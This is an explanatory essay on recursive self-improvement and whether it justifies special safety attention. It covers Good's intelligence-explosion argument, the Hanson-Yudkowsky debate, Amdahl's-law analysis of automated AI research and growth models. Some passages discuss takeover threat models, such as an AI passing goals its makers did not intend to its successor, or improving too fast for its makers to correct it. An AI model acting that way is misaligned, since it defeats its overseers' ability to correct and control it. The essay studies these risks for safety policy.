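# Recursive self-improvement as a criterion for special safety attention to a technology

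## What recursive self-improvement is, and what it would mean to use it as a criterion

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves its own design or its successor's, and the improved version is better at making the next improvement. The term comes up mostly in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), because an AI system that is good at research could do research on AI. Some writers hold that this one property sets a technology apart for safety purposes. If they are right, it might also serve as a criterion for other dangerous technologies, from nuclear weapons to engineered organisms, which would then deserve special care mainly to the extent that they have this property.

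The argument behind the idea comes from the mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has four steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any that people could design.
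4. The better machine is also a better designer, so the process repeats. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later quotations often leave out this condition, but *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of research on catastrophic risk from AI, quotes the passage in full.

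The argument depends mostly on step 4, which Good's definition does not establish. The philosopher David Chalmers later supplied the missing premise, that a gain in intelligence must bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next machine. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) restates it in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Without this premise, every machine can be better than the one before without an intelligence explosion. For example, if the first redesign adds 10% to a machine's ability, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the improvements never end, but ability levels off a little over 20% above where it started.

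Good later reversed his view of what the argument meant for safety. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By 1998, in an autobiographical fragment quoted by the New Statesman (2023), Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines. The loop is the same in both versions, but Good had become less confident that anyone would be in a position to control it.

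### Changing, improving, and improving at improving

Software that alters itself is common, and most of it has nothing to do with Good's argument. Yampolskiy sorts it into three levels.

A program can modify and replicate itself indefinitely without improving. For example, a computer virus may reshuffle its own code each time it spreads, so that detection software fails to recognise it, while its underlying algorithm stays the same. This is self-modification, because the virus changes its own code. It is also self-replication, because the virus makes copies of itself, which need not be better than the original.

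Self-improvement raises performance while the method of improving stays fixed. Yampolskiy's standard example is the genetic algorithm, a program that generates many variants of a solution, scores each against a set measure, and breeds the next batch from the best scorers. The solutions get better while the procedure stays the same, and gains become smaller and rarer after the easy ones have been made.

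Recursive self-improvement also requires the system to get "better at getting better". Yampolskiy illustrates the difference with computer memory. A system that acquires more memory of the same kind will run better, but it has learned nothing about improving itself. A system that engineers a faster kind of memory, then uses that advance to engineer its next upgrade, would fit the definition. In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working software that met this definition.

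A compiler, the program that turns human-written code into something a machine can run, is a useful borderline case. Some compilers also optimise the code they translate, and a programmer can feed such a compiler its own source code. Yampolskiy's illustrative figures are a 20% gain in efficiency on the first pass and 3% on the second, with the gains then shrinking to nothing. The program improves itself several times, but the improvement stops because the faster compiler has no optimisation techniques that the slower one lacked. Wen (2026) makes the same distinction in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of current methods: "repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement". Wen finds that some recent AI systems do get better at producing their own updates in limited settings. That is more than Yampolskiy could report eleven years earlier, but Wen finds no evidence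 yet of self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

Yampolskiy also requires that a true case escape diminishing returns and make larger improvements over time. This requirement is awkward in a definition meant to guide precautions, because nobody could tell whether a technology met it until the process had run for some time, and by then the precautions might be late. The weaker definition requires only that each version be better than the last at making improvements. The gains may still shrink as the remaining problems get harder, so this definition leaves open whether an explosion follows.

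### What counts as the self

If each generation replaces most of the previous one's code, it is hard to say what "self" is being improved. Yampolskiy noticed this problem and half-seriously proposed the term "recursive source-code improvement" to avoid it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop past human level, uses the word "self" "in a purely structural way". It means only that AI helps to produce better AI, which then helps to produce still better AI, so no single program has to persist through the changes.

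On this reading, the loop can run by several routes. The most obvious is better code and designs, including chip designs, and another is data. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go with a fixed design, because each generation learned from what the previous one had worked out in play. Genewein and colleagues add cooperation among many agents, where specialisation frees resources that the group can reinvest. They give the example of Einstein, who could not have derived general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for food, whatever textbooks he had. They are unsure how much this route will matter for AI, because groups of AI agents today gain mostly from working in parallel and seldom specialise deeply.

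The loop can also include people. Yampolskiy called this indirect recursive improvement and was uneasy about it, since the human scientists in the loop do not get smarter. The philosopher Toby Ord does not share this reservation. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon fizzle out. A summary of an interview with Ord, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), contrasts this with the older picture associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a single program rewrites its own source code and reaches superintelligence before anyone can intervene. Today's loop consists of thousands of researchers working with AI systems, which take over coding and simple experiments first and perhaps more of the research later.

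Others keep the term for the far end of that range. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, defines it as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds, "We are not there yet." Genewein and colleagues, who use the term more loosely, think that weak forms of the loop are arguably running already. These statements are compatible because they set the threshold at different values of the automated share, the fraction of the work of designing the next version that the technology itself does. Ord's usage begins just above zero and Anthropic's at or near 100%. A regulator who wrote "recursive self-improvement" into a rule without choosing a value could be describing something every large AI company already does or something none has achieved.

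The writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) takes a sceptical view of the same issue in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Salvaggio thinks the important question is whether an automatic signal can replace human judgement at each point in the loop. Where people still choose the questions and notice when an approach has failed, the "self" that improves is a company with software in it. This description seems right, but whether it should reassure us is less clear, because such a company can also speed up. Defining the "self" broadly enough to include staff also raises the worry that the whole economy might count as improving itself.

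### Three claims about safety

Most new technologies get ordinary precautions such as product testing, liability for harm, and rules written after accidents. Special safety attention means precautions beyond these, such as dedicated research, thresholds that trigger extra duties, licensing, moratoria, or bans. For recursive self-improvement in AI, Ord lists careful monitoring, meaningful human control, a monthly limit on capability growth, forced pauses at set levels of capability, and bans on certain approaches. In the interview, Ord prefers a moratorium, which holds until society finds a compelling case for lifting it, to a pause, after which development resumes by default.

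Someone who proposes recursive self-improvement as the criterion for such measures might mean any of these:

- The sufficiency claim: any technology capable of recursive self-improvement deserves special safety attention.
- The necessity claim: only technologies capable of recursive self-improvement deserve it.
- The proportionality claim: other technologies deserve it mainly to the extent that they share the property or feed a process that has it.

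A government adviser could, without contradiction, want to license laboratories that automate AI research solely because of the recursive self-improvement loop, and also want strict international control of nuclear warheads. The adviser would reject the necessity claim, because warheads call for strict control even though they do not design better warheads. The adviser would also reject the proportionality claim, because the reason for controlling warheads is that they destroy cities, regardless of any contribution they make to a self-improving process.

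The necessity and proportionality claims also have different implications for the machines that make advanced computer chips. These machines do not redesign themselves, so the necessity claim implies that they deserve no special safety attention. But AI research runs on the chips they make, so the proportionality claim implies that they deserve a good deal of it. Ord mentions extending restrictions upstream to the handful of companies that make crucial chipmaking equipment.

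Even the sufficiency claim, the most modest of the three, depends heavily on the definition of recursive self-improvement. If the term covers loops whose gains soon taper off, as it does in Ord's usage, then a program that gets slightly better at tuning itself for one narrow task and then stalls would qualify for special attention, which hardly anyone would want. The claim becomes plausible only if it sets some minimum for how far the loop could run or how general the improved abilities are.

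The word "special" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the technology ranks higher on the same scale as every other technology, because recursive self-improvement makes severe harm more likely or faster. Or it could mean that the technology needs a different kind of attention, because the ordinary approach of releasing a technology, watching what goes wrong and correcting it stops working once the loop is running, however intensively it is applied.

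We can separate the two readings by imagining a technology that advances just as fast for an unrelated reason, such as a surge in funding. If it deserves the same precautions, then the reason for them is speed, and the loop is only one cause of speed. Three of the four dangers Ord describes in the interview would arise in that case too. Capabilities could outrun safety work, society might not get the warnings from weaker versions that it got with cars and guns, and the first company to speed up could gain an overwhelming lead. In the fourth, which requires the loop, an AI system with goals its makers did not intend could pass those goals on to the successor it is working on. So Ord's list mostly supports the "same scale" reading, though the fourth danger may be a difference in kind.

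### Who holds which claim

The sufficiency claim, applied to AI, has well-known supporters. *Levels of AI self-improvement* attributes to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom the view that past a certain threshold an AI would develop so fast that its makers could no longer change its goals, which would be a difference in kind. Ord gives a more hedged version, writing that recursive self-improvement "might be extremely dangerous" and that this could justify legal restrictions, but thinks an intelligence explosion probably won't happen.

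The closest explicit statement of the criterion comes from the technology investor Elad Gil, in *AI safety technology vs species threats*. Gil distinguishes "merely another technology risk", a kind people have survived many times, from a risk to the whole species, and argues that AI would need up to two breakthroughs to move from the first to the second. One is AI that codes itself and evolves. The other is robotics, which Gil allows may be enough alone, so even this version of the criterion does not strictly require self-improvement.

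Others reject the necessity claim more directly. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) calls self-improvement "not a necessary condition for doom", since people might build a dangerous superintelligence without help from AI. He grants, however, that most accounts of AI risk rely heavily on it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) attribute the concern to a combination of properties, including speed, wide deployment and the ability to act across many domains. They also point out that people can do severe harm by misusing systems with little autonomy. Both works discuss only AI. If the necessity claim fails even there, it is harder to defend when the comparison includes pathogens and warheads.

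MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) come closest to the proportionality claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that AI able to replace human research labour could compress decades of technological development into years or months, and that this would bring a range of grand challenges, of which AI takeover is only one. Their argument ties the urgency of other technologies to the loop. The proportionality claim adds that those technologies would deserve little attention without the loop, which their argument does not imply. No one seems to have defended either the proportionality claim or the necessity claim at full strength in print. Both are still worth testing, because a criterion that ranks all dangerous technologies would be far more useful than one that only identifies AI as dangerous.

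### Why the question became practical in 2026

For about sixty years after Good's paper, governments could leave recursive self-improvement to philosophers, but that became harder in 2026, when AI companies began to describe it as part of their own operations. In May, Anthropic co-founder Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. In June, Favaro and Clark disclosed that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic was adding to its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, though people still chose most of the goals. By September, leading laboratories were saying that autonomous improvement was near, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

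Salvaggio doubts that the trend extends that far. Recent gains are largest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Those gains don't necessarily mean that AI is getting better at the other things research requires.

But companies have started to attach commitments to recursive self-improvement before that dispute is settled. Favaro and Clark write that Anthropic would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They add that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

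## How it differs from the feedback found in every technology

If a company of researchers and software can count as a "self" that improves, so can many other things. A lathe cuts the parts for a more precise lathe. Engineers design computer chips with software that runs on the previous generation of chips, and programmers use a compiler to compile its own next version. Scientists invent instruments and statistical methods that improve science, and competing firms find better ways to run a firm. In each case, the output of a process helps to improve the process. Someone could object that recursive self-improvement is therefore the same thing as technological progress, and that a criterion that applies to every technology is no help in deciding which ones need special care.

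Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson that AI differs from the lathe in kind. Another view is that they differ in degree, but by enough to matter. Parts of the debate, and most of the later evidence, point towards a difference in degree.

### Hanson's tool company

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a long series of blog posts in which the two argued about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. "Foom" is their word for a sudden takeoff.

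In Hanson's terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other. These links can form circles, where A aids B, B aids C, and C aids A. If a circle is short and its links are strong, its tools can improve together especially fast, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. He thought that storms usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had been large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

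Hanson then imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to push a set of tools through such a storm in private. It would sell very little and use each improvement to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs were low enough to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

The closest real case he knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse. Engelbart's 1962 paper, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, proposed using computers to make people better at understanding and solving complex problems. In a passage quoted by Nielsen (2015), Engelbart describes "a way of life in an integrated domain", where people use hunches and trial and error alongside good notation and electronic aids. His team set out to build tools that would help them build better tools. In 1968 they demonstrated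 a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco.

If better tools could ever let a small group pull far ahead of the world, Engelbart's group had an unusually good chance, because it was working early on the most powerful invention of the century and understood in detail what the tools would look like. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson noted that the tools did not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. He doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much. Most tools need thousands of small insights before they become effective, and those usually build up across a large community of makers and users. Hanson therefore asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds, or a single one, to succeed where UberTool would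 fail.

One team that lost its funding is weak evidence about tools in general. Hanson's explanation matters more than the case itself, because it would apply to any small group, however well funded. But it is an argument only against one group pulling ahead of everyone else. A whole industry could still speed up together, which is consistent with Hanson's own history of storms.

### Yudkowsky's reply

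Yudkowsky had already written down much of his answer. Yudkowsky (2006), a draft of the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* that came out in 2008, argues that it is a mistake to treat AI as one more advancing field, comparable with medicine or energy. A skyscraper will not start doing its own engineering, however tall it gets. Taken together, the chapter and Yudkowsky's posts in the debate make roughly this argument:

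1. Technology improves because something improves it, and so far that has been the human brain.
2. People do improve themselves to a limited extent. They learn and practise, and some discoveries help them to make further discoveries, so knowledge feeds on itself.
3. These gains have not reached the brain's underlying machinery, which is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. Every new tool goes to work with the same kind of inventor.
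4. An AI that was good at designing AI would change the inventor. Each version would have better tools than the last, and would also be better at thinking of the next improvement.
5. Past growth is therefore a poor guide to what such an AI would do, because the connection in step 4 was missing throughout.

On this account, Engelbart's tools fell short because they made typing and editing easier but left the hard part to the brain. Cutting and pasting is much quicker than retyping a page, but it does not supply good arguments. Yudkowsky contrasted these tools with an imaginary mouse that raises its user's IQ by one point with every click. Engelbart's team also got most of its technology from outside. Yudkowsky pointed out that if a group produces only 1% of the progress it relies on, a 50% improvement in its productivity speeds up that progress by only 0.5%.

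The physicist David Deutsch has questioned whether a new kind of inventor would matter so much. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an online list of objections and replies, quotes him as seeing no reason to single out AI, since "we already have billions of humans". The list's reply is that software has large advantages over brains even at the same level of intelligence, because it can run faster, copy itself and coordinate on shared goals. Copying is self-replication rather than self-improvement, but it adds researchers. Raising and training a human scientist takes more than twenty years, whereas a company can start another copy of a trained AI as soon as it has a free computer.

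A harder problem for Yudkowsky is that step 3 relies on an estimate of how much tools contribute to invention when they leave the brain unchanged. Neither he nor Hanson had measured this. If the contribution is large, the old kind of feedback is stronger than Yudkowsky supposed. Hanson asked whether he really thought that an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant 10% as a generous figure, and that he was counting only improvements that people could reinvest in making still better tools.

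### Intel with faster computers

Chip design is an awkward case for Yudkowsky because engineers use computers to design computers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), one of his posts in the debate, he proposed judging how strong such a loop is by imagining an outside change to the process's output and asking how much the process would then speed up or slow down.

He explained the idea with money. Someone who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single $10,000 bond gets an extra $500 a year, with no further increase. Someone who holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest gets compound growth of 4% a year. Both people use their earnings to raise their earnings. To tell a strong loop from a weak one, suppose each investor unexpectedly receives $10,000. Someone who habitually invests half of any windfall will earn more from then on, while someone who buys one $100 bond every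 year regardless will see no lasting difference.

The same test for Intel in 2008 would be to give its engineers only computers from 1998, or computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. Yudkowsky took the power of computers to be doubling about every eighteen months. He guessed that the older computers would lengthen this to about nineteen months and the newer ones would shorten it to about seventeen, and he invited anyone from Intel to correct him.

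Jed, a commenter who had worked in Intel's process engineering area for two years, did so in the comments. Chip designers rely on physical simulations to find the circuit paths that limit a chip's speed, and better simulations let them work closer to the limits. Jed estimated that computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles run hundreds of times faster. Yudkowsky replied, "I had no idea they depended so heavily on actual physics simulations".

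However, Jed did not think that chips would improve hundreds of times faster. Making transistors smaller takes a lot of physical experimentation, much of which a faster computer would not speed up. To be conservative, he assumed that this part of the work would go no faster. This work limits how many transistors fit on a chip, so he expected the extra computing power to go mostly into more radical designs.

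Tim Tyler, a regular opponent of Yudkowsky's in these discussions, thought that testing Intel alone was a mistake. Intel's chips also help the people who write its software tools, design the other parts of its computers, and post useful information online. Taking modern computers away from Intel alone would leave most of the feedback loop intact.

Both replies suggest that ordinary technology contains more feedback than Yudkowsky had allowed for. AI still differs, but the contrast is now between a moderate feedback loop and a potentially much stronger one.

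Yudkowsky also described the strong extreme, in which the engineers, along with the rest of the economy, are themselves software running on the chips they make. The first doubling of computer speed would take eighteen months. The engineers would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take nine months, and the one after that four and a half. If someone gave them chips from six doublings ahead, their progress would become 64 times faster. He called the scenario thoroughly unrealistic and used it only to show how much engineers who run on computers differ from engineers who use them.

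### Hanson's rejoinder

Hanson's main rejoinder, which did not depend on the facts about Intel, was that many important innovations have let people deliberately change something they previously had to take as given, and that each has made it easier to improve everything else. Even so, the overall rate of growth has very rarely changed. He saw no reason to reserve the word "recursive" for changes to the machinery of thought. We can describe almost any new thing as unprecedented or familiar, depending on which features we emphasise. Pointing out that AI has a new feature therefore could not settle the question, and the two sides had to argue about which features matter for growth.

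He also thought "recursive" could mean two different things. If it means that growth accelerates, then whether AI research is recursive is an open question, and calling it recursive assumes the answer. If it means that several causes of growth form a loop, each promoting the next, then AI research clearly qualifies, but so do many loops that never accelerate growth. He added that Yudkowsky's model was extremely stark and left out things that even the simplest standard models of economic growth include.

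Hanson is right that a definition cannot show that AI will take off, and this includes the weaker definition of recursive self-improvement, which allows for shrinking gains. But his argument doesn't show that the new loop is unimportant. Most past innovations did not change the growth rate, which is a reason to expect the same of the next one, but the strength of that reason depends on how closely the next one resembles them.

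Yudkowsky conceded some of this, agreeing that most AIs would not grow explosively and that a loop can stall for an extremely long time if its output levels off. When a commenter complained that his use of the term kept shifting, he answered that recursion is a way in which one version of a system can differ from another, and "not something which is true or false of a given system". In Intel's case, the useful question for him was whether much more computing power would speed up progress tremendously or only by a small fraction.

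That is close to the claim that the property is a matter of degree, but the debate produced no scale for placing lathes, chips and AI.

### How much of the work the technology does

Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest a possible difference in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), whose 22 authors include people at OpenAI and Anthropic. They accept that earlier technologies had feedback loops, such as better chips powering better chip-design tools, but argue that AI may differ in how much the systems contribute to producing the next generation. As AI takes over more research tasks from people, each advance in software speeds up a larger part of the work that leads to the next advance.

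A simple formula shows why the automated share matters so much. Suppose that designing the next version takes one unit of time, and that the technology speeds up a fraction *s* of the work by a factor of *m*. The rest of the work still takes 1 − *s*, while the faster part now takes *s*/*m*. The whole job therefore speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*m*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a tool does its part of the work ten times faster than people did, and that part is 5% of the job, the whole job goes only about 1.05 times as fast. If that part is 80%, the whole job goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast tool could then make the job no more than 5 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 20% at the old speed.

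| Automated share (*s*) | Speed-up with a tool 10 times faster | Most that any tool could achieve | Further gain if the tool's speed doubles from 10 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.3% |
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.35 | 2% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 5% |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 | 17% |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 | 49% |
| 100% | 10 | no limit | 100% |

The right-hand column shows the feedback, which is the gain to the next round of work when the tool itself improves. At a share of 5%, a tool that becomes twice as fast makes the next round 0.3% faster. This is technically a loop, but it would be hard to notice. At 100%, the whole improvement carries over to the next round.

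The formula also applies to the argument about Intel. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, computers from ten years ahead would be about a hundred times as powerful. If using them cut eighteen months of work only to seventeen, less than 6% of the original time must have been spent waiting for computers, which puts Yudkowsky's guess near the top row. Jed's account implies a larger share, but not necessarily a dramatic speedup. If design were half the work and became hundreds of times faster while the physical half stayed the same, the whole job would go about twice as fast. The imaginary engineers who run on their own chips are in the bottom row.

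Yudkowsky's point about the brain also fits here. If unaided human thought accounts for 95% of the work of invention, better tools can hardly speed it up, however good they become. An AI that also does the thinking moves the process down the table. He presented this as a new kind of loop, but in these terms it is a very large increase in *s*.

The formula is crude. It assumes that tasks happen one after another and that people do not reorganise their work, whereas in practice they might run more simulations and fewer physical tests once simulations became faster. It also counts only speed, so it leaves out any benefit from an AI having better ideas than its human colleagues. And *s* is a share of the time the work would otherwise take, which is easy to confuse with a share of the output. The figure of more than 80% for Claude's part in Anthropic's new code, for example, is a share of output.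 If writing code took up a quarter of the time (an invented figure), *s* would be about 20%, and a tenfold speed-up in that share would make the whole job only about 1.2 times as fast.

### Four questions to ask of any technology

The debate and the formula suggest four questions that we could put to any technology that seems to improve itself:

- Does the loop reach the thing that does the improving?
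- How large is the automated share?
- How long is the generation time, meaning the time from one version to the improved version put to work on the next?
- Do the gains per cycle grow or shrink?

The generation time determines how quickly improvements accumulate, but it is easy to overlook because it doesn't affect how good each improvement is. Suppose two technologies both improve by 10% per cycle, and one has a cycle of a month while the other has a cycle of five years. The first will be about three times as good after a year, and the second will take sixty years to make the same progress.

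The question about gains per cycle is usually the hardest to answer in advance. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) describes two opposing pressures. Each improvement makes an AI better at finding more improvements, but the easiest ones come first, so those that remain are harder to find. Both pressures exist in any technology with a feedback loop, and the loop's structure doesn't determine which is stronger.

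Machine tools rate low on most of these questions. A good lathe helps a factory make the next lathe more precisely, but it doesn't help an engineer think of a better design. For most of their history, machine tools did almost none of the design work, though they did much of the cutting. Each generation took years to design, build and sell. Precision has improved for two centuries, mainly because people kept finding ways to improve it.

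Chip design has a stronger loop. Simulations find problems that engineers would struggle to find by hand, so computers do a real part of the intellectual work, although people still decide what to build. Chan and colleagues point out that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, so the generation time is long. The gains per unit of research labour have also been shrinking, so computer hardware, like some other fields, has needed substantially more labour over time to keep up the same rate of progress. But these answers can change. AI systems already help with chip design, which raises the automated share, and Chan and colleagues mention that AI might speed up robotics enough to automate chip production.

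AI research produces systems that then do some of the research, so the feedback loop partly reaches the thing doing the improving. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic figures showing that the share of its research and development work completed autonomously by AI, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If we treat 26% as roughly the automated share, even an infinitely fast AI would speed up research and development by a factor of only 1.35. On this measure, people were still limiting the pace in August.

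The generation time in AI can be very short. A company can use improved software for further research almost immediately. New models take longer, since a large training run can last three months or more, but developers can keep improving a model after its main training. It is unclear how much they can improve it this way.

The size of future gains is the most uncertain part. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the returns to research effort (*r*), which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate after full automation. The central estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three the plausible range extends well below 1. A shortage of computing power for experiments, or a few tasks that resist automation, could also slow the loop. Chan and colleagues think the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the level an intelligence explosion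 would require, but are probably approaching it.

They estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers, though the figure could be about ten times too high or too low. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and they divide this by the roughly 500,000 tokens that AI models used in one set of tests on research tasks that ran for up to eight hours. The estimate assumes AI systems as good as human experts that cost no more to run than today's. Leading AI companies employ only thousands of human researchers, so even the low end, 2 million, would be an enormous expansion. The billions of humans in Deutsch's remark matter less to this comparison, because very few of them work on AI.

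A technology can also do well on one question and badly on another. In the debate, Yudkowsky brought up Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. Eurisko solved problems using rules of thumb. It also had rules for inventing and revising rules, and it could apply these to themselves, so its loop reached the thing that did the improving more directly than any lathe or chip. But each round of changes led to too few useful new ones, and Eurisko stalled even with Lenat helping to weed out bad rules. A regulator who asked only whether a program can rewrite its own method of improvement would have had to treat Eurisko as a special danger.

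Recursive self-improvement comes in degrees, as Ord's inclusive use of the term implies. Machine tools have a little of it, chip design has more, and AI research has more still, with the degree increasing quickly. Although every technology improves itself, a high degree of self-improvement can still justify special safety attention.

Equal increases in automation don't strengthen the loop equally, though. Automating the first half of the work can at most double the speed of progress. Automating 95% can increase it at most 20-fold, and automating the last 5% removes that limit. A rule that applied once AI did "most of the work" might take effect while the loop was still fairly weak. The loop might then become strong within months if the automated share kept rising as fast as it did at Anthropic in the middle of 2026.

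## When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Even if AI did all the work of designing its successors, progress could slow down. The loop speeds up only if the ability to make improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them.

### One equation, several outcomes

Many models of recursive self-improvement start from a single equation:

dA/dt = k · A^p

Here *A* is the technology's capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and *k* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent *p* controls how much a gain in capability speeds up further gains. If *p* is 1, doubling the capability doubles the rate of improvement, so growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if *p* is above 1, and more time if *p* is below 1.

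The table gives the times when *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1.

| *p* | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for *A* to reach 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1,023 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | 62 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 1.9 |

Every row except the first describes recursive self-improvement. When *p* is 0.5, a more capable version is better at making improvements, so it adds more capability per unit of time than its predecessor did. Each doubling still takes longer than the last because it requires twice as large a gain. We therefore can't tell from the presence of recursive self-improvement alone whether a thousandfold gain would take 2 units of time or 62.

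### Chalmers's premise and Thorstad's objections

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion needs *p* to be at least about 1. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) gives the name "proportionality thesis" to the premise Good left out, that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in design ability. Suppose the first machine to surpass all humans is 10% more intelligent than its designer. If the thesis holds, that machine can design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. Forty-nine such steps would multiply intelligence a hundredfold.

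Chalmers accepts that the thesis might fail. Intelligence could have an upper limit, returns could diminish, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. But the argument still works if the thesis holds for only one kind of system we can build, and only for enough steps to reach superintelligence. The thesis also doesn't have to be about intelligence. If better programmers can create still better programmers, programming ability could explode, and other abilities would rise with it to the extent that they depend on programming.

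The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that even so, the premise has little support. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Chalmers defends it only briefly, by observing that small differences in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, seem to produce large differences in what people design. Thorstad also points to computer hardware, where the best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, but he thinks the evidence suggests much slower growth. He adds that good ideas get harder to find and that bottlenecks can hold up research.

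The hardware comparison is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, a loop can be strong even if one of its links is weak. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that a loop's strength is the product of its links. If 1% better hardware makes an AI only 0.5% more capable, but 1% more capability speeds up hardware progress by 3%, the combined strength is 1.5. Second, "33 million times more intelligent" has no clear meaning without a scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale. Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. This problem also affects Chalmers, who concedes that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version.

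Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) uses human evolution as evidence about the returns a mind would get from reinvesting its thinking in better minds. Human brains are only three or four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and that growth took a few million years, which suggests that returns to better brains were not falling steeply. This is evidence about how much ability better brains produce. It is weaker evidence about the full loop, because natural selection redesigned the brains and did not become more intelligent as they improved.

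None of these arguments comes close to giving a value for *p*. Economists have made more progress by asking the narrower question of how the supply of research labour compares with the difficulty of finding ideas.

### Where the exponent comes from

Charles Jones published the standard model in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

*A* is now the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is their productivity. If the exponent λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as the easy ones run out.

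With a fixed number of human researchers, *p* is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress fades. In Jones's account, technology has kept growing exponentially because the number of researchers has grown too.

Ord shows what changes when AI does the research. Let *A* measure how efficiently AI systems use computing power, and let *C* be a fixed amount of computing power (usually shortened to "compute"). If the systems become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many of them, so L = C · A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

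dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

The exponent *p* is therefore 1 + λ − β. Closing the loop adds λ to it, and progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. If β is 0.5 and λ is 1, *p* is 0.5 with a fixed human workforce, so progress fades, and 1.5 with AI researchers, so progress accelerates.

The letter *r* has two meanings in this literature. Ord uses it for the exponent called *p* here, while Chan and colleagues, like most people who estimate these quantities, use it for the returns to research effort, λ/β. Both quantities cross 1 when λ equals β, but they otherwise differ. In the example just given, *p* is 1.5 and λ/β is 2.

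### Estimates of the returns to research

If doubling research input doubles software efficiency, the returns to research effort, *r*, are 1. If it quadruples efficiency, *r* is 2.

The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 mentioned earlier come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for the number of researchers, and compared its growth with estimates of how quickly software had improved. For language models, the central estimate was 1.89, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision, it was 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09). The range for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, was wider still, from 0.38 to 2.71.

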